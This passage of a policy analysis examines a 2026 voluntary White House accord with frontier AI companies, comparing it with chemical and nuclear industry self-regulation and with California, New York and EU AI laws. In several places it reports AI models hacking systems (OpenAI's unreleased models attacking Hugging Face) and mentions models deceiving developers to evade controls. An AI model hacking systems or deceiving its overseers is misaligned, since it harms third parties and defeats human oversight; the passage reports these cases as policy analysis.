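The engineer who left Anthropic wanted a pause so that "superhuman" systems would not escape human control, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Amodei and Altman then also called for slower development. Trump rejected new guardrails and warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose", his name for both AI and data centers.

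Trump still had political reasons to offer the public something. Many communities opposed new data centers, which was awkward for Republicans before the midterm elections on November 3. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. He signed the accord on September 29 and called it "almost like a constitution".

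### What the 308 words require

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces or paraphrases most of the 308-word accord. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up "four layers of controls and audits". Only the companies have duties under the accord. Trump's signature does not commit him to propose a law, pay for inspectors or help the companies slow down together.

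The first layer is internal controls. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That clause is the easiest part of the accord to test because it requires a result. Outsiders can't see a company's controls, but the victim of a hack can often detect it and complain in public. The rest of the layer is much vaguer, with no standard for the monitoring and no consequence for a model that does badly.

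The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems get fixed. Companies must "empower" this team, the same word the 2023 commitments used about trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues could not find adequate public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI had kept that promise. The accord is no more specific. It gives the team no minimum budget and no right to delay a release, so a company could comply by renaming a group it already has.

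Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". This is a narrower question than whether a model is safe. If a company checks a model for knowledge of biological weapons with a short quiz, an auditor could truthfully report that the company gave the quiz and followed its own rules, even if the quiz would miss a dangerous model. Each company designs its own controls, so one with undemanding controls may pass more easily.

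Each company also chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit, since the White House says the companies hire the auditors. The accord does not define what makes an auditor independent. An auditor that hopes for a second contract has some reason to go easy on its client, although it also has a reputation to protect. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and the accord does not entitle the government or the public to see them.

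The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems. This is the only enforcement in the accord, and how well it works will depend on who controls the board. Zuckerberg and Musk have enough votes at Meta and SpaceX to replace directors who displease them. This part of the accord may change very little for OpenAI, which has already agreed to a stronger check by letting its nonprofit's safety committee halt a release.

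The signers add, without promising anything, that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, appeared with Trump and called the accord a "statement of principles". He also told reporters that an earlier House report's proposals for legislation had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, according to Duball. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump can veto its bills.

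The line about codification could still embarrass the companies. They describe the controls and audits as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". If a legislator copies the four layers into a bill, any signer that lobbies against it will have to explain why the law shouldn't require controls and audits it called critical.

The accord has required little of its signers so far. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to take them. A careful company and a careless one could both sign it without changing much, so a signature does not help outsiders tell them apart.

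Trump expects the companies to enforce the accord themselves. "They're really going to be policing each other," he said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). They have some reason to, because a disaster at one company could bring regulation and public anger on all of them. But each company's audit reports go to its own directors. Unless the companies choose to share these reports, Google will know little more about xAI's safety controls than the public does.

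### How the accord differs from the 2023 commitments

The 2023 commitments covered more companies and more subjects, while the accord goes further into how a company runs itself.

| | 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 16 companies | Six companies and the president |
| Timing of checks | Mainly before release | During training and deployment |
| Outside scrutiny | Testing of models | Assessment of the company's controls |
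| Public reporting | Models' abilities, limits and risks | None required |
| Security of model weights | Included | No specific promise |
| Board oversight | None required | An independent committee |

The largest loss compared with the 2023 commitments is public reporting. Wang and colleagues could score those commitments, at least roughly, because companies had published evidence about many of them. A company can keep every promise in the accord without publishing an audit, so researchers may have very little to score.

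The attention to training is an improvement, because promises about what a company does before a launch applied too late to stop unreleased models from attacking Hugging Face.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, neither set of promises requires a company to stop if a model's risks pass a threshold. Under the accord, a board committee that learns of a serious problem must get it fixed, but the company can keep training in the meantime.

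The accord also leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 commitments. But new regulations would end the 2023 commitments and not the accord, because the accord's signers promised to carry out the four steps whether or not a law requires them.

### The first deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump said he would name about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". A task force of government officials has since followed up on the accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's science advisers to report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability".

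The accord contained no dates. On December 3 the task force met all six companies and agreed on the dates below, which Stan takes from a White House statement.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
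| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the accord more specific. In January, journalists can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal would be informative. But the companies have to finish very little by then. They must hire an auditor by December 31 and must also publish a plan for the controls, but they have no deadline for completing an audit or putting the controls fully into practice. Each company also sets its own minimum standards.

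The promise about the board is even weaker. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House wrote that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by January 31, so a company whose committee doesn't meet could say that it tried. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the new dates don't make it binding.

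Missing a deadline may still be riskier for Trump's critics than for his friends. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo that called the company hostile. Anthropic could reasonably worry that he would treat a late audit as further proof that it can't be trusted. A company on better terms with the administration might expect more patience, and so feel less bound by the same voluntary promise.

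The officials may also hear less from individual companies. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the companies and the task force will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This will save time and may help the companies agree on common standards, but it may also make it harder for officials to notice if one company is doing much less than the others.

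### Is the accord a start or a substitute?

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and called it a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

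There is a decent argument for starting with voluntary audits. Few people have audited a frontier AI company, and a law written now might require the wrong checks. A year of these audits could teach legislators what to ask for, but they would learn much more if the companies let them read the results.

Critics doubt that the accord will lead to anything stronger. It provides neither the legal liability nor the regulation that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called for in response. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said that letting the companies police themselves was "no substitute for hard law", according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. He was particularly worried because new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart. Even if the board committees meet on time, their first reviews could come four months after the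 signing, and a company could release several models before then.

Aronoff (2026) is harsher in *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want*, accusing Trump and the tech chiefs of sharing a "sense of total impunity". Her headline overstates what Trump gave away, because the accord repeals no law and companies can still face lawsuits and state regulation. Yet a weak agreement can do harm if it persuades people that a stronger one is unnecessary. At San Francisco's Tech Week, about a week after the signing, founders and investors told each other that the government's hands-off approach would raise profits.

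It is hard to show that the accord has displaced any legislation, because Congress was already deadlocked and Trump already opposed a federal law. The critics will have been right if, when a serious bill reaches the new Congress, the companies cite their voluntary audits as a reason to reject it.

### Were the slowdown calls sincere?

Some critics thought Amodei and Altman were trying to please investors before taking their companies public, and to protect themselves in case the midterms turned politics against AI.

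The first motive is less obvious than it sounds, because investors in a fast-growing company do not usually want it to slow down. But a chief executive who warns that AI agents could take over the internet is also advertising how powerful the technology is, and investors may prefer a company that looks responsible. Anthropic's prospectus gave similar warnings, including one about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Those warnings are weak evidence of whether anyone is sincere, because securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors.

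The midterms are a more plausible motive, since most Americans favored a slowdown and Democrats had a good chance of winning. Trump was still in office, though, and could do the companies more immediate harm than Congress could. Altman had more to lose than Amodei, because the administration was already hostile to Anthropic. But Trump responded with only a rebuke and invited both companies to lunch within weeks, so the risk turned out to be small.

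Amodei and Altman could both call for a general slowdown without promising to slow down alone. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers may then pay more for less. A joint pause could break that rule even if the companies agreed to it for safety. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

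We would expect Amodei's request from someone who wanted a slowdown and knew that his company would lose by stopping alone. It would also suit an executive who wanted to discuss business with his rivals, or who wanted a respectable excuse for carrying on. Altman's position leaves less room for excuses, because if OpenAI can do its safety work without a waiver, the public can judge the company by what it does without one.

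On September 18, chatbot subscribers filed the lawsuit in AP's headline against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers think the companies really agreed to hold back their products, while the cynics think the executives were only talking. Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since competitors can reach the same opinion without making a deal.

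Even a weak lawsuit can make executives more careful about discussing a pause. With less coordination, each company has more to lose by pausing, which makes its own promise harder to keep. A broad antitrust exemption would also be risky, because the largest companies could use safety talks to set rules that suit them and burden smaller laboratories, which were already complaining in August about being left out. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies that they may share the results of safety tests but may not agree on release dates.

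The accord's signers agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, which could be a lawful way to do some of what Amodei wanted. But Trump's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had, on its own, postponed pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He presented the essay as a second part of his September call for a slowdown, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

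Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees off teams that push the frontier, many of them to work on alignment. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

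The timing of the delay counts in Anthropic's favor because the midterms were over and its shares were already trading, so the motives critics suggested in September do not explain it very well. A newly listed company may still want a reputation for caution, but its new shareholders could object to lost time.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated through modeling that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks.

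Both could be right, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic gave up and the forecasters were estimating how much the world benefited. Other companies did not stop when Anthropic did. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research, so it may start training in January with better methods than it would have had in November. A company's large sacrifice can be some evidence of its intentions even if it does very little to reduce the danger.

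Yet because research continued, the delay probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. The company could use its computers for other work in the meantime. Some of the delay's benefit was also commercial, since stolen weights would give a competitor Anthropic's most expensive product. By Spence's test, a purely commercial company might have accepted part of this delay too.

The staff transfers are better evidence. Researchers who can improve frontier models are scarce, and rivals can get ahead while they work on alignment. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued for this reason that the delay was only one of several sacrifices. But Anthropic could quietly move the researchers back, so the size of the sacrifice depends on how long they work on alignment.

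Outsiders can check little of this. They did not see the original schedule, so they can't rule out that a technical problem contributed to the delay, and they may not be able to tell when training begins. Anthropic is now a listed company and could be sued for misleading investors about the reasons, so an outright lie is less likely.

The delay also weakens Anthropic's February argument that it could not commit to some safeguards alone. The company has shown that it can delay training for six weeks on its own. That doesn't prove it could stop for a year, but it could at least promise to delay that long again if a model failed a stated test.

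Anthropic will also need to decide in January whether its security and alignment have improved enough for training to begin. Under the accord, it should have an outside auditor by then. If it asked the auditor to check those improvements before training started, and published the findings, the public would have better evidence than Amodei's word.

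## How well has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Trump said the accord's signers would police each other. American chemical companies and nuclear plant operators have both tried this, each after a disaster that turned the public against the whole industry. The chemical companies' program did little or nothing to cut pollution, while the nuclear operators' program has a reputation as one of the great successes of self-regulation.

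### The chemical industry's pledge

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The public blamed chemical makers in general. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company therefore couldn't repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched a program called Responsible Care and required all of its roughly 180 member companies to take part.

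Members promised to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it never had.

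Federal law requires many plants to report their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was not statistically significant in a stricter test that accounted for lasting differences between companies. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the program began. Non-members sped up their cuts in emissions by about 11 percentage points a year, and members by less than 2. The program may have led campaigners to put more pressure on the companies outside it.

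These comparisons could mislead if the companies that joined were the ones with hard-to-clean plants, because their slow progress might then have nothing to do with the program. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that did not directly affect the plant they were studying. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make it cheaper for Dow to join, but would not directly change emissions from its plant in Louisiana.

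Using data from 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to undoing roughly four years of progress. The estimate would be wrong if companies applied what they learned at one plant to their others, but there is little sign in either study that the pledge made members cleaner.

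The same two economists found that the program worked much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a benefit of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

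A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. Companies may need little more than good advice to prevent explosions. Similarly, an AI company has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its models, but weaker reasons to prevent misuse that harms strangers.

### Why a pledge can attract the worst performers

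Responsible Care suffered from adverse selection, in which an offer appeals most to those the offerer least wants to attract. Suppose that joining a program costs every company 1 in dues and paperwork. Membership is worth 3 to a dirty company, because it reassures regulators and helps in lawsuits, but only 0.5 to a clean company that has little to fear, so only the dirty company joins. This is the reverse of Spence's example, where only the more productive workers got the education.

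A demanding entry test would change the result. If members had to meet an emissions limit that would cost the dirty company another 4, it would no longer join just for the badge. The badge would then be worth more to clean companies because outsiders could use it to help distinguish them from dirty ones.

Adverse selection only partly explains which chemical companies joined. King and Lenox found that large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They found no evidence that dirty companies rushed in later or that clean ones left. The members therefore included both clean and dirty companies, and the public couldn't tell them apart.

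Most of the leading American developers signed the White House accord, so adverse selection in who joins is less of a danger than moral hazard. A company may relax once it has signed, because signing protects it from criticism whether or not it keeps its commitments. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists both problems.

### What outside certification changed

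The chemical industry did respond to its critics. In 2002 the program's defenders said a modern management system had replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, members had to hire independent auditors to certify their management systems, and all had to complete the first round by the end of 2007.

In 1998 a campaign group found that only 25 percent of the members' facilities it contacted were willing and able to share information that the program required them to make public, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

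Two studies tested whether certification helped. Both compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same period, which removes the effect of industry-wide changes. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, but they probably would have detected a dramatic one.

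The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, not how much it polluted. A company could have an excellent system for pursuing an easy goal. The accord's auditors will assess each company's own controls, so they face the same limitation.

Certifying management systems can help. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program modeled its certificates on the international standard ISO 14001, and two careful studies found that plants certified to that standard cut their pollution more than others did, according to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues. But those plants had generally chosen to be certified, whereas Responsible Care required certification of all members, including those with no interest in improving. Certification also had less to add by 2002, when laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the program's original activities, up from 13 percent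 in 1988.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the industry lost the public's trust, and utilities canceled about 100 planned plants. That year, the companies that ran America's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute is called *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that a disaster at any one plant could ruin the whole industry.

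INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators, who know where problems tend to be missed. The teams visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Once a year, the chief executives meet privately and see all the plants ranked from best to worst (Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*).

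Bad ratings also cost money, because they affect a plant's insurance. The writer Jack Devanney points out that under the federal Price-Anderson Act, plant owners in effect insure one another against a major accident, and that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to want the others inspected strictly.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, backs up INPO. INPO normally keeps its reports confidential, but King and Lenox note that it has twice shown its findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees calls the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO can be polite to a stubborn operator because both know the commission may step in.

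Reactors became much more reliable. In the 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have and had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. Thirty years later, it produced 91 percent and had none, and radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) is the source of these figures. Wallace was a senior executive at a company that owned reactors.

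We can't tell how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the operators gained decades of experience. Researchers have therefore tested Responsible Care's failure much more rigorously than INPO's success. INPO and the government's inspectors also both missed a large hole that acid had eaten in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers discovered it in 2002.

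Even so, INPO shows that confidential inspections can be useful if the people who read the results can act on them. The accord's audits can be confidential too, but no rival, insurer or regulator can follow them up.

### What happened when Boeing certified its own work

Government oversight of self-regulation may not help if the regulator relies too heavily on the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. Boeing's employees approved much of the 737 MAX this way.

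The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically in response to a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know this. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots had to train in a simulator. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

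A House committee that investigated the crashes concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much. It also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees who did the FAA's work said they had felt undue pressure. These employees were supposed to protect the public from Boeing's mistakes, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

Delegation can work. The FAA had used it for decades while flying became far safer. Boeing admitted in a 2021 criminal settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A company can also deceive a regulator that delegates nothing, but a regulator that does less of the work itself is less likely to notice. Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf.

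After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the company's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, phoned Trump to vouch for the plane, but Trump grounded it the next day. By then, most other countries had acted, and two crashes had made the danger hard to deny. Executives may find it easier to persuade a president to delay a safety rule when no disaster has happened yet.

### When facilities kept their promises

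*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which industrial facilities that promised to police themselves actually did so. It covered US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. In the earlier model, monitoring raises d, the chance that someone detects a broken promise. Monitoring competitors may lower G, because a company gives up less by behaving well if its rivals have to do the same.

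But facilities were less likely to keep their promises if they had made them under an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel argue that heavy-handed enforcement can weaken people's own motivation to comply. Companies under threat may also promise anything to end the threat, or regulators may mostly threaten the companies least likely to improve. Whichever explanation is right, a government that wants sincere promises would do better to inspect every company regularly than to single out one and demand that it sign a commitment.

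Facilities with a history of breaking the rules, where the public most needed self-regulation to work, were also less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. Enforcement may also be uneven, since politically connected companies have faced less of it from at least one federal agency, the SEC.

### How frontier AI compares

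In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King looks back on this research and writes that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and check compliance clearly and impartially. The table adds conditions suggested by the chemical and nuclear cases.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
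|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | About 180 | 26 | Six signed the accord, but Chinese rivals did not |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Partial |
| Outcomes that outsiders can measure | Toxic emissions | Shutdowns, radiation exposure | Few |
| Outside inspection | None required until 2005, then of management systems | By peers and by the government | By auditors the companies choose |
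| Credible threat of law | Pollution laws, but no legal penalty for ignoring the codes | The regulator can close a plant | Some state laws, no general federal duty |

The AI industry's main advantage for self-regulation is that it has few major companies. Six chief executives sat around a table at the White House, and each would notice if another stopped attending such meetings.

AI companies share a reputation only up to a point. Most Americans distrust them, and a catastrophe at one would hurt the whole industry. But when OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement, some of its users moved to Claude within days. A company that can win customers from a rival's scandal has less reason to help that rival avoid one. Nuclear operators rarely had this incentive, because most sold electricity in their own regions.

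Measurement is even harder. An emergency shutdown is a small, countable warning that something is wrong at a reactor. The nearest equivalent in AI may be a model getting into systems it should not have reached, as in the four incidents that Anthropic reported. If every developer had to count these incidents in the same way, outsiders could at least see who was improving. Without a common rule, the company that searches hardest for incidents will report the most and look the worst. King and Lenox similarly worried that members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier in their results partly because those members reported their emissions more carefully.

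The accord requires outside inspection, which Responsible Care lacked for its first 15 years. But audits of chemical companies' management systems had no discernible effect, so hiring an auditor is not much of an achievement in itself. The legal threat is also weak outside a few states.

Competition and secrecy are the biggest obstacles to copying INPO. James Ellis, who used to run the institute, explained in a 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, that other industries can't replicate it because nuclear operators compete little, use nearly identical technology and have no trade secrets to protect from one another. AI companies differ on all three counts. Google would be reckless to let OpenAI's engineers examine its unreleased models. Government testers or independent groups such as METR could inspect the models instead, but they would have less experience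 building them than a rival's engineers. They would also have to work much faster than INPO, because a developer can release several new models in the two years between INPO's visits to a reactor.

Even INPO's admirers don't usually recommend it as a substitute for government regulation. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission urged the oil industry to create something similar, but only as "an important supplement to government oversight".

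Ellis also credits INPO's success to an industry-wide crisis. Nuclear executives let their competitors inspect and rank them after seeing the market for new reactors collapse. AI companies have suffered no comparable loss from the Hugging Face attack, and two months after it, OpenAI was seeking billions more from investors.

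## What can laws and courts enforce that promises cannot?

An American AI company that ignored its own safety framework used to risk little besides its reputation. On January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 took effect and made following the framework a legal duty. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

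### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages the risks of models it uses only internally, among other things. A company whose framework commits it to testing every model for knowledge of biological weapons now breaks the law if it skips a test. In the earlier model, F, the penalty for breaking a promise, is no longer zero.

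The law also sets a deadline for safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called "experimental", 22 days before publishing its first report on the model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others, and a large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, which a company might try to stretch to cover a public trial.

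Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, so an executive can be wrong about a model's safety but can't claim that the company ran tests it never ran.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for Google. A court's finding that a company had lied about safety would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

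SB 53's main weakness is that each company still writes its own promises. The law sets no minimum level of safety, and a company can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause without violating this rule. Requiring companies to follow their frameworks may even encourage them to promise less, because each specific commitment gives the attorney general another reason to sue.

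### The attack that the law missed

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But most kinds of incident count only if someone was hurt or the damage was catastrophic. The law defines catastrophic damage as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in losses.

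When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet this threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One category, which requires no harm, covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

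Legislators had weakened the bill before passing it. A California Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that limited some categories of reportable incident to those causing actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. According to another California Legislature analysis, amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Reporting fewer incidents means less work for companies and officials, but harmless incidents can be useful warnings, which is why nuclear operators track emergency shutdowns.

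State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the attack on Hugging Face, Wiener said that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but that August asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

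The whistleblower rules also leave some disclosures unprotected. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. This protection is strong, but it covers only disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI fired him over his communications with METR, the independent evaluator examining the attack. METR is not one of the listed recipients, so SB 53 might not protect those communications even if he is right about why he was fired.

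In September 2026, the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of the danger of losing control of the models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The watchdog could publicize the alleged breach but could not sue for the penalty.

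### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher than SB 53, but the final version was similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that legislators removed mandatory outside audits after fierce opposition, and that the final text also dropped whistleblower protections.

The European Union's AI Act imposes broad duties on developers of powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out detailed ways to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, so the company must show in some other way that it complies.

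| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models under the strictest rules | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations, or chosen by the EU's AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
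| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the company must disclose its extent | Optional, with disclosure | Required by the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to reduce a model's risks or withdraw it. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a serious cybersecurity breach, so it would be more likely than California's to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

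Whether the Commission will use these powers depends partly on politics. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminate against American companies. A large fine for an American AI developer could therefore lead to tariffs that cost European exporters a good deal, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate.

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring outside evaluations. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually skeptical of regulation, calls the mandatory transparency in all three states' laws "the right starting point".

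### California and others sue OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on two laws much older than SB 53. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state stop a "public nuisance", meaning something that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

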